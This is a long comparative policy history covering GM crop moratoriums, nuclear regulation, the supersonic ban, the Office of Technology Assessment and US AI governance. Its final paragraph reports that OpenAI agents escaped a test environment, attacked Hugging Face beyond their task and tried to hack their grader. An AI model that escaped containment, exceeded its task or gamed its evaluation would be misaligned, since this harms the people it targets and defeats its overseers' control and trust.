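When ministers could not agree, the law let the European Commission, the EU's executive, grant the approval itself, but the Commission also held back. No law required the moratorium, so it depended on both a blocking minority of ministers and the Commission's unwillingness to override them.

The EU met the fairly clear condition for ending its moratorium when new labeling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. On May 19, after ministers had again failed to agree, the Commission approved the sweet corn that Britain had supported. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* described the approval as the first since mid-1998.

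The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. The EU denied that a moratorium had existed. In September 2006 the WTO (2006) announced that a panel had found one in force from June 1999 to August 2003, the month the panel was established. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the panel called the moratorium "general" because it affected every pending application and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it.

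*Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, published by the US Trade Representative (USTR), reports that the panel found the moratorium broke the rules because it caused "undue delays", as did the procedures for 24 of 27 individual products. The other claims against the moratorium failed. This part of the ruling did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether Europe's precaution was unscientific, although the case is sometimes described that way. The panel did fault several national bans for lacking a proper risk assessment.

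Although trade law could make the EU decide on GM crops, it could not make Europeans plant them. In June 2005 a majority of 22 member states voted to keep national bans on products the EU had already approved, as LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* reported. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing GM crops without showing that they are dangerous. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain, but the EU imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

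### Why Switzerland's five years became twenty-five

The Swiss moratorium of November 2005 was formal, with its scope and end date written into the constitution. It still allowed researchers to run field trials and companies to apply to sell imported GM food and animal feed. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) explains that the time was meant for gathering scientific evidence and writing good rules to protect conventional farming.

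Parliament has since extended it five times:

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To finish a national research program |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition, and the value of a GM-free label to farmers |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2021 | December 2025 | Unsettled questions about gene editing, and expected changes in EU law |
| 2025 | December 2030 | To finish a law on gene-edited plants |

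The first extension followed the original plan. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) argued that the research program would not report its results until 2012 and that the country would then need time to act on them. The program reported no special danger from GM crops. By then, however, the condition for ending the moratorium had changed to public acceptance, which research on pollen and soil could not provide. People are also unlikely to get used to Swiss GM crops while growing them is banned.

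In 2016 the government proposed special zones for GM crops and rules for keeping them apart from ordinary ones. The next year Parliament rejected the proposal and extended the moratorium. It also deleted the requirement that the government write such rules, work that might have allowed the moratorium to end.

Extending a moratorium is also easier than agreeing on a replacement. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, 30 want to keep the moratorium permanently, 35 want to replace it with strict licensing, and 35 want to replace it with light rules. Both groups that want a replacement would rather extend the moratorium than accept the other group's proposal. An extension therefore beats either replacement by 65 votes to 35, even though 70 members want the moratorium to end.

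Something like this happened to the government's 2025 draft law on gene-edited plants, which both supporters and opponents of genetic engineering rejected. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the moratorium is popular among organized groups. In the 2021 consultation, 80% of the 116 respondents supported an extension, including all 25 cantons that took part. The government's expert committee on biological safety opposed it. In 2025 the lower house voted 153–42 for the latest extension, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Swissinfo reported that nobody in the upper house voted against it.

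Few people lose much from another extension of the Swiss moratorium on GM crops. Farmers can advertise their products as GM-free, and in 2009 the government saw no urgent demand for the crops from farmers or shoppers. In the UK, mitochondrial donation was also confined to research for years, but families with a fatal inherited disease wanted that restriction to end, and the HFEA was ready to supervise its use in treatment.

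The moratorium now runs until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the Swiss biosafety committee (SECB). The University of St. Gallen law brief *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues that Switzerland should reconsider the moratorium because the evidence increasingly shows that GM plants are no riskier than conventional ones. A proposed popular vote on genetic engineering in farming has failed to qualify. Its supporters say thousands of signatures went missing, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* (2026).

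### New rules for gene-edited plants

*New genomic techniques* change a plant's own DNA at chosen points or add genes from plants that could breed with it. These changes may be impossible to tell apart from those made by ordinary breeding. In July 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that plants made by newer methods of targeted mutation came under the law on GM organisms.

The EU adopted a separate law on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16, but according to the European Commission it will not apply until July 17, 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. The old rules remain in effect until then, and the Commission still has to write the detailed rules needed to implement the new law.

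The law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have come from nature or conventional breeding, although the Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques* reports that negotiators excluded those with herbicide or pest resistance. Developers must have a plant's category 1 status verified but do not have to do the GM risk assessment, and only seeds and other planting material need a label. Other gene-edited plants fall into category 2, which remains under adapted GM rules, and countries may refuse to grow them. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

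Six governments voted against the law in April and three abstained. According to Changeur's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*, Austria objected that skipping risk assessment violates the precautionary principle and that shoppers will not be able to tell what they are buying. The Swiss draft would loosen the rules less than the EU law and would require a risk assessment for every such plant.

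England moved first, with an act in 2023 and detailed regulations in 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) sets out the rules for each part of the United Kingdom. Farmers in England may grow approved gene-edited plants. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell them, but farmers there may not grow them. In Northern Ireland, nobody may grow or sell them. Devolved government and post-Brexit trade arrangements explain these differences without assuming that the four nations have distinct cultures of risk.

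### What explains the opposite decisions?

Religion helps explain the American ban on funding embryo research, but it explains differences between countries much less well. Americans are more religious than Germans on average, yet an American company can legally do experiments for which a German scientist could be imprisoned. Religion also does little to explain the pattern of decisions on genetically modified crops.

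Economic interests explain the decisions better. American farmers wanted crops that made weeds and insects easier to control, while Swiss farmers saw more value in being GM-free. But Switzerland and Germany did not welcome the technology, even though Syngenta has its headquarters in Basel and Bayer is German, which suggests that large companies did not usually get their way. In Britain, supermarkets probably mattered more than either company, because a chain that dropped GM ingredients lost little and could win customers from a rival that kept them.

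People also accept a technology more readily when they can see how it benefits them. Europeans have used insulin from genetically modified microbes since the 1980s with little protest, and British shoppers bought GM tomato paste when it was cheaper. The first GM soybeans mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. Visible benefits cannot explain American acceptance by themselves, because American shoppers gained little that Europeans did not. The lack of labels probably helped, since people seldom object to an ingredient they do not know they are eating. Embryo research was also easier to avoid than unlabeled soy, since people who were offended by it did not have to take part.

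The comparison between the HFEA and the agriculture ministry makes trust a plausible cause in Britain, and it fits the idea that the British accept the judgment of experienced public servants until those officials fail them. Trust is a less convincing explanation elsewhere. Austria banned a GM maize in 1997, the year about 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering, but it did not find its first case of mad cow disease until 2001. Britain created an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000 and the EU set up a food safety authority in 2002, but neither brought GM food back to European shelves. Either lost trust takes decades to rebuild, or many Europeans had objections that no regulator could answer.

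American individualism looks stronger than the opposite decisions suggest. Congress refused to pay for embryo research but left most private work alone, just as the agencies left GM crops largely to the companies that made them. In both cases the default favored private choice. The ban on considering modified embryos for pregnancy is an exception, because it also stops private clinics.

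## How pauses and oversight regimes end: nuclear power, supersonic flight and technology assessment

Switzerland has kept a five-year moratorium on GM crops in place for two decades, but other governments have dropped rules that looked permanent. Governments can drop such rules in at least five ways, some of which require no announcement.

*Repeal* is a formal decision to remove a rule, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI. *Expiry* ends a rule on a date fixed in advance unless somebody renews it. In January 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attached conditional dates of this kind to several of its regulations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. *Loss of funds or staff* leaves a law in place with nobody to carry it out. *Non-enforcement* means that officials are available to apply the law but do not. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the video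 app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and for most of 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. *Conversion* keeps an oversight body but gives it another purpose, as when the NIH's recombinant DNA committee took up gene therapy.

Repeal and expiry happen on recorded dates. The other three kinds of ending may go unnoticed for years, and a count of the laws in force would not show them. Nor would it show postponement, which the EU has used for some duties in its AI Act.

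### Abandoned, or no longer needed?

A pause succeeds if it ends because its exit condition was met, as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 did after the Asilomar meeting. A government abandons a pause if it ends the pause while the original worry is as strong as before.

Oversight regimes seldom include conditions for ending them, so judging whether one should end requires working out what harm the rules were meant to prevent and whether anything has made that harm less likely. If evidence of such a change came before the decision to end the rules, it may have caused the decision, but officials who promise to repeal a rule and then look for reasons have decided on other grounds.

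A good safety record is hard to interpret, because the rules may have produced it. Suppose that inspected reactors have one serious accident per 1,000 years of reactor operation and uninspected ones have ten. A country with 100 inspected reactors can expect one accident per decade, but has about a 37% chance of having none. After a decade without one, its politicians might decide that the inspectors are unnecessary and remove them, in which case the country could expect ten accidents in the next decade.

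### Promoter and regulator

The United States has already abolished one nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. These duties conflict because strict rules raise costs for the industry that the agency is supposed to build up. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the choice of sites were too weak, according to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Another NRC history concludes that the AEC gradually lost the public's confidence because it put its military and promotional work first.

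By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. On October 11, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened on January 19, 1975. The promotional half of the AEC became a research agency that merged into the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress kept nuclear oversight in place and gave the regulator more autonomy. The industry's supporters accepted this because a regulator that nobody believed was of little use to them.

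### The order of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of having less nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels.

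The order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish the new rules. It required the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on license extensions for old ones within a year. It also directed the agency to cut staff, while allowing the teams that license new reactors to grow, and to shrink its independent safety committee to the legal minimum. The NRC must also weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This partly converts the agency by restoring some of the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

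A year later, NRC (2026) reported several firsts. The agency had permitted construction of an advanced commercial reactor, TerraPower's in Wyoming, and approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, which its owner had begun to decommission. It had also renewed the licenses of 18 reactors, including one in under 12 months. The order was not solely responsible, since TerraPower's 2024 application and the work on reopening Palisades both predated it.

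Rewriting the rules has gone more slowly. In March 2026 officials still expected to meet the November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By May they had finished five of 27 planned rules. In September the chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The first major change to the reactor rules under the order came only in October (Hale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026). It lets companies reuse test results from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorized. In November the NRC announced a rule limiting its safety committee to novel or especially important matters (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). It had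 planned to publish that rule in June.

The White House caused some of the delay itself. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026), former officials describe a new requirement that the White House review significant NRC rules before the public sees them. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. The NRC also lost more than a tenth of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term. Faster licensing requires more reviewers or simpler reviews, and a smaller staff had to write the rules needed to simplify reviews.

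### Proportion or autonomy?

Supporters of the overhaul think it restores a sense of proportion. Their best example is the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and instead require stronger precautions as doses approach the limit. McDermott (2026) collected opinions from both sides in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. A former State Department official called ALARA a "moving target". Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, pointed out that a worker who wears a full suit and respirator to avoid a tiny dose may suffer more from the heat than from the radiation.

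ALARA rests on the *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero. Trump's order calls the model unscientific. It is hard to test at very low doses because the predicted extra cancers are too few to detect among those with other causes.

The limits themselves are another matter. American workers may receive 5 rem a year, while the international commission on radiation protection recommends an average of no more than 2. Scientists commonly estimate that 100 rem raises a person's chance of a fatal cancer by about five percentage points. On the linear model, a worker who received the full American limit every year for 30 years would therefore add

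30 × 5 × (5 / 100) = 7.5 percentage points

to that risk, against 3 points at the international level. Actual doses have been far lower. The NRC expects them to stay low without ALARA, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, but workers received those low doses while ALARA was in force. The agency had earlier declined to adopt the international limit because workers were already below it. If ALARA goes, that reason becomes weaker, and Higley suggests that the United States may then need to lower its limit.

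Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, wants the NRC to improve ALARA instead. He notes that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost. He also objects to a plan to raise one standard for a plant's radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, based on the dose to a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. Both figures are below the general public limit of 100.

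The other complaint is that the NRC can no longer decide for itself. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025, the first such firing in the agency's history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". When the NRC and the White House disagree about a rule, the president now decides. Camacho also reports that a senior Energy Department adviser sits on a committee steering the NRC's reforms, although the department's job is to promote nuclear technology. Nieh, however, told Reuters that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

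These two disputes are separate, because even a fully independent commission could have decided that ALARA was excessive, and some respected people outside the administration think it needed clarifying. But the NRC has clearly lost much of its autonomy over rules. It is harder to judge how independent its decisions on individual reactors are. The best evidence of independence would be the NRC refusing a design that the Energy Department had authorized, or demanding expensive changes to it.

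It is also uncertain whether the old rules kept companies from building reactors. Lyman blames cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance. If the NRC starts to approve reactors within 18 months and utilities still don't order many, that will support his explanation.

Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials told Axios (2025) that public confidence could collapse if people thought politics counted for more than safety. The AEC's history gives them some reason to worry, though distrust took about 20 years to bring that agency down.

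### Three countries that turned against nuclear power

A phase-out ends a technology, but governments can also end the phase-out. Sweden, Germany and Japan all turned against nuclear power after accidents, with very different results:

| | Sweden | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors at the time | 6 running in 1980, 6 more planned or under construction | 19 in 2002 | 54 in early 2011 |
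| Decision | Phase-out by 2010 | Phase-out by the early 2020s | No formal phase-out, but all reactors stopped |
| Reversals | Replacement reactors legal since 2011 | Extended in 2010, extension canceled in 2011 | Restarts since 2015 |
| Reactors in 2026 | 6 running | None | 15 restarted |

Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Voters could choose among three proposals, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The winning proposal, with 39% of the vote, let the country finish and use all 12 planned reactors first. Parliament set 2010 as the end date. By 1985, Sweden had twice as many reactors as at the time of the referendum.

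In 1997 the parties dropped Sweden's 2010 deadline for phasing out nuclear power but agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, which shut down in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 a center-right majority voted 174–172 to let companies replace the ten remaining reactors, but no company did. Between 2015 and 2020 the owners decided to close four of the ten because electricity was cheap and, at first, because a special tax made nuclear plants less profitable.

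Energy prices then rose, and a right-wing government took office in 2022. Sweden's parliament removed the limit on the number of reactors from January 2024 and approved state loans and price guarantees in 2025. The state-owned utility Vattenfall plans small reactors beside its Ringhals plant, but nobody has started building one.

Germany's Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities and made it law in 2002. Each plant could produce a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. Less than five months after the parliamentary vote, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

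Merkel suspended the extension within days and had the oldest plants switched off. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 60 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June the Bundestag voted 513–79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. Germany's reactor safety commission had meanwhile found the country's plants better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima. But Germans had come to take a remote risk more seriously, and politicians risked more by ignoring them.

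The gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closure of Germany's last three reactors by only three and a half months. They closed on April 15, 2023, and one poll at the time found that 59% of Germans disagreed with the decision. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the phase-out a serious mistake, but the state had agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion for their losses, and the owners are dismantling the plants, which is usually harder to reverse than a law.

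Japan never passed a phase-out law. Its reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after Fukushima local leaders would not agree to restart them. By May 2012 none was running, so Japan had a de facto moratorium. Two reactors then ran for about a year, but Japan again had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same arrangement that had discredited the AEC. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO. In September 2012 Japan opened a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which introduced stricter standards the following July that every reactor had to meet before restarting. This gave the shutdown a condition for ending, which owners could meet by building higher sea walls and installing better backup power.

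By January 2026, when TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the Fukushima disaster, 15 of Japan's 33 remaining reactors had returned to service. The Nuclear Regulation Authority showed that it can refuse a restart in November 2024, when it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But it has sometimes given way to politicians, as in 2023, when its commissioners voted 4–1 to accept a government plan that lets some reactors run for more than 60 years. The government now favors nuclear power and plans for it to supply about a fifth of the country's electricity by 2040.

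The comparison fits the delegation argument about trust, though not perfectly. Japan replaced a discredited regulator, and local governments could then consent to restarts by relying on the new regulator's findings, but many residents and some courts still refused. German regulators had not suffered a comparable scandal, yet Germany closed its plants, so trust in the regulator cannot have been the only factor. Germany also had a large antinuclear movement with a party of its own, which Japan lacked.

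### Lifting the ban on sonic booms

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government sent military jets over Oklahoma City to test whether people could get used to the booms. After six months of several booms a day, about a quarter of those surveyed said they could never live with them. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land, with exceptions for authorized tests.

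The rule limited speed, although the harm came from noise. A company that designed a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not legally have flown it across the country at supersonic speed, so the ban removed much of the reason to design one. The ban also specified no conditions under which it would end.

On June 6, 2025, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency missed the December 3 deadline and published its proposal on July 2, 2026. The proposal would replace the ban with an interim noise standard, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Knobbe Martens, another law firm, reports that aircraft could fly at any speed if their boom raised the air pressure on the ground by less than 0.11 pound per square foot. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that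 retired in 2003, produced about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed limit.

The FAA gave two reasons for calling the ban outdated: greater commercial interest, and flight techniques that keep booms from reaching the ground (Beveridge & Diamond). The best-known technique depends on temperature. Sound travels at about 295 meters per second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock wave bends upward as it descends. In still air it never arrives if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which allows a speed of up to

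340 / 295 ≈ 1.15

times the local speed of sound. That is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner.

Engineers have understood this since the 1960s. Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in early 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, a few months before Trump ordered the repeal. The order therefore followed the arrival of new technology, or at least a convincing demonstration of an old idea, but evidence about how people would react was still missing. NASA had built another aircraft, the X-59, to find out how communities respond to quieter booms, and it first flew in October 2025, four months after the order.

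The timing of the ban's repeal was therefore political, but technology made a sensible replacement possible. Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* lists restoring American leadership in the field among Trump's reasons. Repealing the ban without a replacement would have left people unprotected, because a Concorde would be as loud today as in 1973. The proposed standard still protects them from the original harm. Whether it does so well enough depends on how many people would mind a boom of 0.11 pound several times a day, which the X-59 was supposed to help measure.

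### The office that Congress stopped paying for

During the fight over the supersonic airliner, members of Congress learned how much they depended on the president's experts for technical advice. In 1972 they created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to inform them early of a technology's likely benefits and harms. The office was an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma by learning sooner, although it had no power to regulate.

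A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose the subjects that the Office of Technology Assessment studied. The office's staff worked with outside panels and set out policy options without recommending one. Over two decades they produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The office had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million when it lost its funding in 1995, the American Physical Society reports.

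Republicans had just won both houses of Congress with a promise to shrink government, and cutting the Office of Technology Assessment, one of Congress's own agencies, showed that they meant it. They thought the office duplicated other bodies' work, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). Its reports could take a year or two, too slow for many bills, and some Republicans resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Bob Filner, a former Democratic congressman quoted in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, said more simply that the Republicans "had to cut something" and that the office had little political support.

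Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so members could revive the office by voting it money (Graves and Schuman, *Fact Sheet*, 2019). They have tried repeatedly. Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, wrote a bill in 2001 and in 2010 asked for $2.5 million to restart the office, aiming to reach $35 million later (Federation of American Scientists, *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment*, 2010). In December 2015 another physicist, Bill Foster, and 14 colleagues asked for funding, but only two of the 15 were Republicans (Ambrose, *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*, 2016). In 2018 the House rejected an amendment to revive the office.

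The most promising attempt to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, for the 2020 budget, failed largely because of a review that Congress had requested. Physics Today reports that the reviewers preferred to strengthen two existing bodies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The head of the Government Accountability Office had already told members of Congress that it was ready for extra work. By then the 1995 claim that the Office of Technology Assessment was redundant had become partly true, because other agencies had taken on some of its work.

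Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology had a weaker start than the OTA but survived. It opened in 1989 on private donations because the government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. The office is tiny compared with the OTA and best known for four-page briefings, many written by doctoral students on short placements. Members can read a briefing before a debate, and abolishing the office would save almost no money. It probably also helped that no incoming British majority had campaigned on shrinking Parliament's staff. But these briefings cannot replace a two-year study, and the office may have survived partly because it attempted less than the OTA.

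### Accidents, prices, elections and trust

Accidents often started phase-outs but did not determine how they ended. Sweden's law allowing new reactors had been in force for ten weeks when Fukushima happened, and it survived. Germany's extension of its reactors' operating lives was only slightly older, and Merkel abandoned it within days. She faced a state election within the month and a strong Green Party that could turn public fear into votes.

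Energy prices mattered most where companies made the decision. Low electricity prices led Swedish companies to close reactors that they could legally have kept running, while high gas prices kept the last German reactors open for a few more months. Prices also changed what voters wanted, but in Germany this happened after the owners had spent a decade preparing to close their reactors.

The American decisions to defund the OTA, overhaul the NRC and lift the supersonic ban all followed elections. No accident preceded them, and there is little sign that the public had demanded them. Few voters cared about the OTA, which made it easy to cut and hard to revive.

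By contrast, when people stopped trusting the AEC and Japan's old regulator, politicians kept the oversight but gave it to more independent bodies. Distrust of a regulator seems to lead to a new regulator more often than to none, at least for a technology that people fear. Four or five famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and distrust of experts can also help politicians who want less regulation. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that oversight ends mainly because the public has lost faith in it.

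Capacity affects whether an ending is permanent. Trump's successor could restore the NRC's freedom from White House review with a signature, but rehiring its experienced reviewers would take longer. Congress has been legally able to reopen the OTA since it closed, but the people who knew how to run it found other work 30 years ago.

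## Artificial intelligence in the United States: self-regulation, state laws and calls to slow down

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by voting to end its funding. The first federal rules for frontier AI were even easier to remove, because they rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke without Congress.

### From the 2023 order to preemption

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on artificial intelligence in October 2023. Its strictest part used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train or release models. According to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies, the order applied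 mainly to the government.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and his administration published its own plan in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* describes a plan to remove regulations and adjust funding to suit each state's "AI climate", although it also supported research on model testing and biosecurity.

The administration and its allies in Congress also wanted *preemption*, in which a national law or order overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, turned against it partly because her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

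In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot cancel them by order. The White House then proposed that Congress preempt these laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but Congress has not done so.

### A testing body without legal powers

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the federal standards agency. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tests models with their makers' consent, but it cannot demand access, delay a release or fine a company.

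Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, points out that the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that no private company can match. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came out a day after a new executive order on AI security and alongside a bipartisan draft bill from two members of the House.

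The June order led to a voluntary testing scheme. Companies may submit an advanced model up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for which models count is classified, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Officials went through the details with leading companies in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules were private. A company that does not know whether the test applies to its model cannot easily prepare for it.

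IFP, a research organization in Washington, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. In 2024 Congress allowed the original institute up to $10 million. If each tester costs $300,000 a year, including computing, $10 million pays for 33 testers and $84 million for 280. More money would give CAISI more expertise but no authority. CAISI has some capacity without authority, because companies do bring it their models, although Bach and Newman's multiplication would give it none. But a company that expected a bad result could stay away.

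### What three states require

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers.

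New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to the financial news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

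These laws require disclosure but do not require a company to get a license before it releases a model. Because each company writes its own framework, a state with few AI specialists can enforce the law without the expertise to design a better framework. The Illinois audits go further by using private experts to check whether the company follows its framework.

The fines are small. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in about

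$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million

a day, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The laws probably work more through embarrassment and lawsuits, since a company that ignores its own published promises gives opponents useful evidence.

Three states can still affect the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and no large AI company wants to withdraw from New York. When a company publishes a framework to comply with one state's law, people in every other state can read it too.

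### Data center moratoriums

Cities and counties have meanwhile used their existing power over building to pause construction of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Neighbors worry about noise, water and electricity bills. In August 2025, after residents protested against a proposed site, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering applications for new data centers for one year.

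A town does not need to understand AI to impose a pause. Local governments have controlled land use for about a century, and they often stop issuing permits for a few months while they rewrite their zoning rules. The pause ends when the new rules are adopted. Cambridge used its existing public health powers in much the same way when it paused recombinant DNA research in 1976.

Zoning officials in Missouri cannot inspect an AI model, and a company refused permission in one county can build in the next. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue that governments need other ways to hold companies accountable. Data center moratoriums would slow AI development only if enough places adopted them to make computing scarce. Most also address local complaints that would remain even if AI models were perfectly safe.

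### The pause nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading company stopped. Also in July, seven companies made voluntary safety promises at Biden's White House.

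The biologists who asked colleagues to postpone experiments in 1974 were postponing the same experiments themselves. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop, so they could only ask others to stop theirs.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, often warns about the dangers of AI but thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

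This is a good objection to a pause meant for laboratory research, but a weaker one to a pause meant for building institutions, which the letter also called for. A government that had started hiring evaluators and writing rules in 2023 would have had three years' practice by the time the models became dangerous.

### The agent incidents and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

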